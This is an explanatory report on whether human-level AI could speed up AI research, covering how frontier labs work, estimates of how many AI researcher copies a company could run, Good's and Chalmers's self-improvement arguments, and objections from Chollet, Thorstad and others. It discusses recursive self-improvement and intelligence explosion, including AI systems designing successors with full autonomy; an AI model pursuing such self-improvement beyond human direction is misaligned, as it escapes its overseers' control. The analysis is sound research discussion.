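# Could human-level AI improve AI research? Individual intelligence, institutions and tools

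## What AI research consists of and what "human-level" can mean

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did almost all of it. A well-known argument holds that if humans can design AI, then a machine that matches human ability can also design AI, and can improve on the design that produced it. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of this argument in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful one in 2010. Critics, including the AI researcher François Chollet, reply that designing AI takes a civilisation, with its schools, companies, shared results and computers, rather than a single human. They think one more human-level mind would add little.

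Human-level AI means an AI system that does intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Which person to compare it with, and whether a single person is the right comparison, depend on what the work involves.

### How a company builds a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. Most are large language models, which are networks with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, computers repeatedly adjust the parameters until the network predicts a huge body of text well. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples and on tasks that software can score, such as programming problems. The finished model can answer questions or work as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. For instance, it can write code, run it and read the error messages.

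All of this takes compute, meaning computing hardware and time on it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs that produce its public models. The other 90% went to experiments, that is, training that did not feed directly into any public product.

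Those experiments are the core of the research, and several groups have tried to list the tasks around them. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on researchers' descriptions of their work. The most detailed list so far is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

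Deciding means choosing what to work on, which projects to continue and who gets the chips. Designing means turning a hunch into a hypothesis that an experiment can test. Building means writing the code and collecting the data. Running a small experiment is nearly as simple as pressing a button, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that a large run spreads over many machines, and that the people watching it rely on rules of thumb and step in when trouble appears. Analysis often raises a new question, and the researcher starts again. Communication includes status reports and feedback as well as papers.

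Companies divide this labour between people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret odd results, from research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. In practice the two jobs overlap. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its work is also divided by seniority: new staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced staff receive a goal and find their own method, and the most senior decide which problems deserve work. Every laboratory also needs people to raise money, hire, buy or rent hardware and manage the offices, but Toner and colleagues leave these jobs out of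 the core of AI research.

### Four inputs

What all these people draw on falls roughly into four kinds: minds, accumulated knowledge, institutions and tools.

Minds come up with ideas, spot errors and make choices. Part of this is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems to work on, which experiments to run and which results to trust. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that staff numbers at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

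Accumulated knowledge includes textbooks, papers, open-source code and a company's private record of what it tried and what failed. Progress since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives one measure of how this knowledge builds up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that most such gains come from many small changes that accumulate. No one now working in the field discovered more than a small fraction of these changes.

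Institutions are the arrangements, such as teams, companies, peer review and funding, that let people work together and make decisions jointly. Tools are software, data and chips, and they have become very expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The borders between these inputs are blurry, including the important one between tools and intelligence. A coding agent looks like a tool when it fills in a function for an engineer, but like a mind when it chooses the next experiment. Toner and colleagues found that observers of current practice split along this line. Some see the start of a self-improving loop, while others see something closer to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Anyone who says that AI progress comes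 from better tools, and counts AI as one of them, has already accepted that AI can improve AI research.

Economists sort the inputs in yet another way. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, human researchers, AI capabilities and compute produce better algorithms, and the existing stock of algorithms makes the next ones easier or harder to find. The models have no separate term for institutions. Institutions may still matter a great deal, but researchers cannot use models of this kind to test claims about them.

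### One small improvement, from idea to adoption

A hypothetical but ordinary example shows how the inputs combine. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Engineers usually lower the learning rate as the run goes on. Suppose a researcher reads the logs of old runs and suspects that the company lowers it too early. Forming that suspicion takes both a mind and accumulated knowledge, in this case the logs and the published work on learning rates that taught the researcher what to look for.

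The researcher now needs chips, and a team lead has a dozen other proposals for the same chips. An institutional process decides which proposals get them, and how well it does so depends on the team lead's taste. Once the proposal is approved, an engineer or a coding agent writes the change, which may be twenty lines in a codebase that hundreds of people have built over years. This step relies mostly on tools and accumulated knowledge.

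The researcher then tests the new schedule by training small models of three sizes with both the old schedule and the new one. She runs each combination four times from different random starting points, because two runs of the same recipe rarely end with the same score. That makes 24 runs, and the main input is compute. Suppose the new schedule does very slightly better at the smallest size, and its lead is a little larger at the largest. The gain might grow with size, or it might be noise. To extrapolate to larger models, researchers use scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size and training compute. The curves are accumulated knowledge, but deciding whether to trust them in this case requires a researcher's judgement.

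If the result holds up, it goes to the people who run the main training effort. They are considering other changes too, and two changes that each help alone can cancel out or destabilise a run together. Colleagues review the code, somebody tests the combination at medium scale, and a small group decides what goes into the big run. This step uses institutions and a lot more compute. Engineers then watch the run for weeks or months. At the end, evaluations (standard tests of what a model can do) show whether the new model is better, though it may be hard to tell how much the learning rate contributed. Somebody writes up the result, which adds to the company's knowledge.

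OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the real process similarly. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others. Small changes, such as adjusting the learning rate, are also typical of the field if Anthropic is right that paradigm-shifting ideas like the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

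### Three readings of "human-level"

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define human-level AI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person cannot do AI research, so three higher standards suit this report better.

One meaning of "human-level" is the ordinary researcher, a system that does the job of a typical member of a lab's research staff, weak spots included. OpenAI set a target just short of this, a "research intern" that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. The company reported in September 2026 that it had reached that goal, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

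Under a much stricter reading, a human-level system must be as good as the best human expert at every research task. No one meets this standard, because the best programmer of chips and the best judge of research directions are almost never the same person. AI systems also have uneven abilities. Anthropic reports that one model is far better than skilled people at speeding up code within a fixed experiment but still well behind them at choosing goals. Such a system is better than the best expert at one task and perhaps worse than an ordinary researcher at another, so its average score is little help in deciding which reading it satisfies.

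In the third reading, human-level AI matches a whole laboratory: what thousands of people achieve together, with their division of labour, shared records and ways of settling disputes. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

Because software can be copied, an AI system that matches one researcher could be run as many. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run at once. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a working day. At that rate, the hardware could run 20 million researchers,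 though the estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power as today's models do. Millions of copies may also repeat each other's work or wait for the same chips, so showing that each copy equals a researcher would not show that together they could do the work of a laboratory.

The human standard also changes over time. Genewein and colleagues note that people can do more with better textbooks and software. The ordinary researcher of 2026, who has coding agents, is therefore harder to match than the ordinary researcher of 2016. A claim that AI matches a researcher is incomplete unless it specifies the researcher's tools.

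### Three outcomes

The word "improve" is as vague as "human-level". In the weakest sense, AI improves AI research if it contributes some of the work, such as writing test code or filtering data. AI already does this, and nobody in the dispute denies it.

A stronger outcome is that AI speeds up research, so the same progress takes less time. AI can contribute without doing this. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% of the original time, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The steps that stay slow limit how much faster the whole project can get.

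The strongest outcome is self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues define as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Suppose that AI cuts the time needed for a given amount of progress from twelve months to six. If the better AI that results cuts the time for the next equal amount to three months, with the same people and chips, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the next amount takes six months again, research is faster than it was originally but is no longer accelerating. By the team's rough calculation, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents appeared, the increase per point has been around 9%, with signs that it is rising.

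Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Chan and colleagues define it as years of advances compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

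An answer for one reading or one outcome does not carry over to the rest:

- One AI system equal to an ordinary researcher joins a laboratory of 1,000 people: AI contributes, and the workforce has grown by 0.1%.
- AI halves the time to the next model, and the model after that takes just as long: research has sped up, and the speed-up does not sustain itself.

Conversely, a system that could not replace any researcher might still speed up a whole laboratory if it were good at the step that everyone was waiting for.

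### The question and the evidence

The question is whether AI that reaches one of these human levels would improve AI research, and by how much, when the work also depends on accumulated knowledge, institutions and tools. A useful answer specifies the level assumed, the number of copies and the compute available to them. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is a further question that depends on the size of the improvement.

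Several kinds of evidence bear indirectly on this question. Studies of human science can show how much able individuals add compared with teams, training and instruments, but human researchers, unlike AI systems, can't be copied. Tests that give AI agents and human experts the same research task measure ability more directly. However, Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on measurement that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out much of the research process, such as generating and ranking ideas. Experiments with groups of agents provide evidence on whether many copies can do what a laboratory does. AI companies hold the best records of real research, and they choose which of them to publish. Economists can use models to estimate how far extra researchers make up for scarce compute, but some of the data they need is missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no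 public figures on how much companies spend running AI systems to do research.

More data may not settle the disagreement either. Toner and colleagues report that experts who expect AI research to accelerate and experts who expect it to level off start from different assumptions about how the research works, so both groups can keep their views after seeing the same new measurement.

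## The argument that a system matching humans could design better AI

People have expected machines to overtake their makers for about as long as there have been computers. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

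I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added the idea that machines would design better machines. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he said that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In the better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

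The 1965 argument therefore starts from a machine that beats every human, and it doesn't apply to a machine that only equals one. The 1959 lecture is closer to the parity argument, the claim that a system matching human ability could design AI and improve on the design that produced it. Good did not specify how capable a machine must be to count as "good enough". The parity argument sets the threshold at human ability, on the grounds that human ability was enough to design the system in the first place.

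In 1965, Good compared the machine with individual people. A machine could be better than each engineer at an aircraft company and still be worse than the company as a whole at designing an airliner.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

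1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also assumes that nothing, such as a war or a ban, prevents it.

Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to the brain and to evolution. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

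The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents who get better at reproducing do not have cleverer children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising, because people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm. Today's language models are made with machine learning, and the steady gains in algorithms since GPT-2 suggest that this method is extendible, at least so far.

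In this step, however, humans can make all the improvements themselves by extending the method they used to build the human-level system. So Chalmers's second premise could be true even if human-level AI contributed nothing to AI research.

Machines take over the design work only in the step from AI+ to AI++. AI₁ is the first AI+ system, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that if one designer is at least δ more intelligent than another, the best system it can create is at least δ more intelligent than the best the other can create. He calls this the proportionality thesis. Since AI₀ could create AI₁, AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is at least δ more intelligent than itself. AI₂ can do the same, and after n generations the gain over AI₀ is at least n times δ, so enough generations produce a superintelligence.

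The proportionality thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total improvement would be only about 21%.

He thinks the thesis is somewhat plausible because small differences between designers seem to produce big differences in what they design. For example, Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. This is weak evidence because Turing learned from mathematicians and worked with engineers, and the comparison attributes their contributions to him.

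Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that avoids the disputed idea of general intelligence. It requires only an ability (his example is programming) that lets a system create others with more of that ability, in proportion to how much the system itself has. The obvious candidate here is skill at AI research, which is easier to test than intelligence and which a system could have without wisdom or common sense.

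### Obstacles, and an objection from doom

Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational, since people may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may not want successors. Others are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

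In a footnote he adds that a shortage of resources is hard to classify, because it might prevent a designer from using an ability or mean that the designer never had it. He says the difference will not matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for AI research. If a brilliant researcher without chips has the ability to design a frontier model and merely lacks the equipment, the parity argument still holds and the shortage is a defeater. If the ability belongs to the researcher together with the chips, the colleagues and the codebase, then a machine that matches only the researcher does not have it.

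The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) objected in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If it worked, he argued, superintelligence would probably exist already. He relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Superintelligent beings would run many simulated worlds, and simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated people, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we built anything that threatened them.

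Chalmers answered Prinz's article and 25 others in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He has some sympathy for Bostrom's reasoning but expects that most simulations would run unobserved in large batches, the way scientists leave programs running overnight. Their creators could seal them off and would have little reason to destroy them. Prinz also suggested that we may destroy ourselves by more ordinary means, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers accepts that this could happen, but it would be a defeater, and he claims only that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters.

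This exchange has little bearing on whether human-level AI would be good at AI research, but other parts of Chalmers's reply have more. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the step from AI to AI+ needs only a small extension, and that more intelligent systems would find new methods. Some critics thought that AI would lack the body or the culture on which human intelligence depends. Chalmers replied that engineers could provide these by giving an AI a robotic body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or by simulating its surroundings, though he conceded that this might take more resources. He also regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the argument might largely depend.

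The reply includes a parody from a teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers and start a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI differs on the last point, since engineers can enlarge a model. The parody still shows that a skill won't necessarily keep improving just because people can use it to pass it on.

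### Humans singly and humans together

The parity argument sounds convincing partly because "human" changes its meaning between the premises. The first premise is that humans can design AI, which is true of people working together, just as it is for building airliners. The second premise is that the system is as capable as a human, which here means one person. It doesn't follow that the system can design AI.

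There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to compare the system with a single person throughout, but then the starting premise is false, because no single person can design a frontier model. The other is to compare it with humans working together throughout. The argument then works only for a system that matches a whole laboratory, which is a much higher standard than most people mean by "human-level".

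A system that matched a whole laboratory would probably improve on its own design. Laboratories build on each model they finish, and the next one is usually better. A system with a laboratory's abilities and equipment should be able to do the same, as long as the method can still be extended.

The same ambiguity affects Chalmers's more careful version. He defines AI+ by comparison with the most intelligent individual, but in his formal argument the first designer in the chain is "us". Suppose, crudely, that a good researcher has a design ability of 1 and a laboratory of 2,000 researchers has an ability of 2,000. The laboratory builds a system with an ability of 5, higher than any person's. The system counts as AI+, but on its own it is a far worse designer than the laboratory. Because it has not surpassed its actual creator, the proportionality thesis gives no reason to think that it could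 build a better system than itself and so start the chain of ever better machines alone.

Human-level AI could still be useful. A system equal to one researcher would be like one more researcher, and if the 2,000 people already there are making progress, adding one should produce a little more. The disagreement is about whether the contribution would stay that small.

### What could close the gap

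The most important difference between an AI system and a new employee is that the AI system can be copied. Raising and educating a researcher takes more than twenty years, while starting another copy of a program takes minutes if there are chips to run it on. Each copy starts with everything the original had learned by the end of its training, so developers don't have to train it separately.

If a project has ten steps and each depends on the one before, ten copies of a researcher may finish no sooner than one. A single researcher who thinks ten times as fast would finish in a tenth of the time, as long as the steps consist of thinking. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a different argument for runaway progress, based on speed and starting with AI that only matches humans. In a 1996 version, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, supposes that computing speed doubles every two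 years of researchers' working time. Once AI systems do the research, they take two years to double their own speed. At double speed the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers points out that physical limits would stop the series well before infinity. The argument also assumes that faster design work is enough to produce new chips faster, but chips need factories as well.

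Software can also run for all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a typical 40-hour working week. A single copy running constantly would still have to think roughly 476 times as fast as a person to match the hours of 2,000 researchers.

Copies might share what they learn. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) suggests that millions of AI workers who pooled their experience could build up knowledge much faster than people do. Sharing is currently difficult because a model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works. A lesson that one copy learns reaches the others only if that copy leaves notes for them or developers use the record of its work to train a later version. Notes can get lost or go unread, as they do in human laboratories.

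Copies can also use the same libraries and computers as people. A million copies can all read the same paper, but they have to share a limited supply of chips. AI systems doing research add to the shortage in a way that human researchers do not, because they need chips to think as well as to run experiments.

Chalmers's reply to McDermott appeals to both speed and numbers. Even if AI could never be much more intelligent than people, he writes, it might do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. This is a fair picture of fast thinking, but the Manhattan Project also employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its money on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. However fast the geniuses thought, they would still have had to wait for the plants.

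### A laboratory of 2,000

A made-up example illustrates how much copying could add. A laboratory with 2,000 researchers adds AI systems that are each exactly as good as one of those researchers. The calculation counts only labour and assumes that everyone's work adds up without overlap. The last column also assumes that the copies work all 168 hours of the week while the people work 40.

| AI copies added | Total workforce | Labour compared with before | Labour if copies never stop |
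|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,001 | 1.0005 times | 1.002 times |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 times | 5.2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 | 501 times | 2,101 times |

The copies are equally capable in every row. Critics such as Chollet are right that adding one copy would make little noticeable difference. Adding 2,000 would double the laboratory's workforce, though not necessarily its chips or managers. A million copies would supply a year's worth of the laboratory's current labour in less than 18 hours, even if they worked only office hours.

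The table shows only that a system no better than one researcher could supply far more labour than a laboratory has now. The last figure is not a forecast of progress. Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can take three months or more, and a million researchers could not make it finish overnight. Economists disagree about how much progress the extra labour would produce when compute is fixed.

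Chan and colleagues offer a thought experiment in favour of large gains: progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it does not follow that ten times more researchers would speed up progress by as much. A restaurant with ten cooks and ten stoves would struggle if it lost nine cooks, but hiring ninety more would not help much.

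### How many copies could a company run?

Hardware mostly determines which row of the table applies. Epoch AI made its estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 by dividing the number of tokens OpenAI's models could process in a day by the number that corresponds to a person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running models, and together these could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At 100 to 600 billion calculations per token for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, that gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second method multiplied about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day by about 4,000 tokens each, then added a quarter for other customers, which gives 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

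A person's working day is harder to express in tokens. If people think at about 380 words a minute, they get through 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a human token and a GPT-5 token may not be worth the same, so Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

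Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together had around 10,000 employees, many of whom were not researchers. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by that of the human brain, gives only about 100,000 digital workers.

Chan and colleagues used the same procedure for their estimate of 20 million, given in the supplement to their paper. In the main text they say more cautiously that one developer could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Their estimate of 20 million is higher than Epoch AI's, even though they assume only about half as many total tokens a day, because they count a working day as 500,000 tokens, while Epoch AI's figures from METR's tasks run up to 8 million.

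Both results measure labour, so they already include long hours and high speed. Twenty million researcher-days of work per day could come from 20 million copies that each do one person's daily work, or from about 670,000 copies that think ten times as fast as people and run around the clock. Multiplying the estimate by 4.2 because software can run without breaks would count the longer hours twice.

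The calculations show how much hardware is available to run AI researchers, assuming such systems exist. Epoch AI says its 7 million workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million assumes that expert-level systems would run as cheaply as today's models. They might cost much more, for example if they had to think longer about each problem.

The assumption about how many tokens a researcher needs can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If an expert-level researcher needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's work, the 20 million copies would shrink to 200,000, still 100 times the 2,000 people at the laboratory in the example. The copies would equal the laboratory's staff only if they needed 10,000 times as many tokens. However, the estimates use all the chips that run models, and a company would not give all of these to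 research. Epoch AI put them at around 44% of OpenAI's total, and most were presumably busy with paying customers. A company that set aside a tenth of them for research would have a tenth of the workers.

Falling costs and rising spending on compute would also allow more copies to run. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to a September 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, the same money would pay for 100 times as many copies after roughly 22 months. Compute spending is also growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. However, the newest and most capable models, which a laboratory would want for research, may remain expensive.

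The most doubtful assumption is that researchers' contributions simply add up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, millions of copies of an ordinary researcher would contribute less than we would expect from their number, and a modest improvement in the model could help more than several million extra copies. Copies of one model also have the same training, so they are likely to share the same blind spots. If a million of them read the logs of the same training runs, many may propose the same change to the learning rate, which the laboratory needs to test only once.

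## The objection from culture, institutions and tools, and the replies

The institutional objection is that progress comes more from culture, institutions and tools than from individual intelligence. If so, AI research is mostly not limited by a shortage of thinking, and adding millions of AI systems to do research would be of little value.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, gave the best-known version in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, also published as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet was arguing against runaway progress, and he and other critics make four claims that people often run together:

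- No individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, so no single AI system will.
- The environment holds back AI research, and brains do not.
- Civilisation already improves itself through its tools, so better minds would change nothing in kind.
- Intelligence belongs to groups, so a comparison between AI and one person makes little sense.

### The record of individuals

Chollet observes that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. If superhuman AI arrives, he argues, civilisation as a whole will have made it, using books, computers and mathematics as well as brains. He says the AI could not then build something better than itself: "No, no more than any of us can."

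He is right about people. But his conclusion about AI follows only if people are varied enough for their limits to be evidence about minds in general, and Yudkowsky thinks people are nearly all alike. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster, and he can't have had much mental machinery that others lack. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to be common to the whole species. Yudkowsky adds that we can't infer that no human could walk on the Moon from the fact that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

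The chimpanzee example counts against the claim that no AI could ever do what individual humans cannot. It is a weaker argument about human-level AI, because a system that only matches a person falls within the range Chollet describes. Also, no human reached the Moon alone. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist said that research on human uniqueness traces language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements in the brain. If so, small changes in individual minds had enormous effects, but through culture and over a very long time.

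Yudkowsky's second example is the board game Go. People become good at Go by studying a large body of recorded games and learning from masters. Even the most talented person, if they had to work out how to play well alone, could not expect to beat a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, started without any human games and became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days. Since a single system surpassed humanity's accumulated knowledge of Go, Yudkowsky asks what makes designing AI different.

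A fairly good answer is that a computer can play millions of games of Go, with rules that always determine who has won, whereas one trial in AI research can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and still give an ambiguous result. Some research tasks do resemble Go. Software can immediately measure whether code runs faster, so a single system might well surpass everything people have worked out about speeding up code. It would be much harder to learn by self-play which research direction will produce useful results in two years.

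Yudkowsky's third example is from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, won an online game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in a forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine badly, probably because speech carries so little information between them. But chess is an unfavourable test for a group, because its members have to agree on one move at a time, while researchers can run different experiments in parallel. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier players. And if slow communication makes groups of people inefficient, it may also limit AI agents that send each other written messages.

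The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang applied similar reasoning to intelligence in his *New Yorker* essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He argued that plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have one of 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a genius. Even someone with an IQ of 300 might only be able to raise other people's to 200, and the process would stop there.

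However, engineers can change a program's code, training data and size in ways that nobody can change a brain. Chiang doubted there were many good candidates for "intelligence knobs" that people could turn without fully understanding the system. Developers of language models have since made large gains by changing code, data and size, often with little idea of how the resulting model works.

Chiang's other example is the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. A programmer who writes a better compiler can use it to translate its own code, and the new version will run faster. Repeating the step only produces an identical copy. All the progress in compilers since the 1960s has come from human programmers. Yudkowsky had used the same example years earlier, so both sides agree that applying a program to itself is not enough to keep improving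 it. But the example doesn't show what would happen if an AI system could do the programmers' job and write the next compiler.

The record of individuals therefore supports the narrow conclusion that a single human-level system working alone probably would not design its own successor. It does not show how much such a system would add to a laboratory already designing one.

### Whether brains are the bottleneck

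Chollet also writes that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and faced few intellectual challenges. Chollet thinks most people's surroundings still give them fewer opportunities than their brains could use. He argues that if brains were the main limit, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional achievements, but they usually don't.

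The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) accepts part of this in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He grants that some individuals have changed the course of history, but argues that intelligence alone was rarely the reason. His example is William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

Chollet's evidence is about better brains, so it doesn't show whether more brains or faster ones would help. A laboratory might gain little from one cleverer researcher but a great deal from a hundred more of ordinary ability. This omission matters most for human-level AI, because its main advantages are copying and speed. Frontier AI companies are also hiring rapidly, which would be odd if they already had all the thinking they could use.

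Yudkowsky replies with a thought experiment in which AI researchers live in a simulation and think 1,000 times as fast as they do now. They can use computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might become 50 times as fast. If instead the computers became 1,000 times as fast and the researchers stayed the same, he would expect progress to become at most five times as fast. If every tenfold increase has the same proportional effect, researchers who thought ten times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 3.7, and computers ten times as fast would speed it up by a factor of at most 1.7.

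These are guesses, and his example makes them look more plausible. He says the next version of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, would come out much sooner. It probably would, because writing software is mostly thinking, but training a frontier model also involves a lot of waiting. To the fast researchers, a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years. To progress at 50 times the normal speed, they would have to make a year's progress in about a week, and a single large training run takes far longer than that. Almost all of that progress would have to come from small experiments, and it is unclear whether they could learn enough from those.

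But Chollet's claim requires the gain from faster thinking to be close to zero, so it fails even if Yudkowsky's guess is far too high. If thinking 1,000 times as fast only doubled the speed of progress, brains would still be a significant limit.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes a more modest claim about bottlenecks. Amdahl's law implies that speeding up nine-tenths of a process can make the whole at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and electricity, and no one can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Thorstad also compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. The remaining problems would be just as hard for AI researchers, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

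His argument from chess, Go and weather forecasting is weaker. The computing power people use for them has grown exponentially, while performance has improved only linearly. But he measures performance in chess and Go with Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means that the odds are growing exponentially.

Thorstad argues against the idea that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In his example, the process still becomes up to ten times faster, which would be a huge gain for a laboratory.

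In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that if a million times as many agents were working on software, chips and energy would soon become the bottlenecks, and further progress would depend on growth in the whole economy. That is likely, but an AI laboratory would still gain something before it reached those limits.

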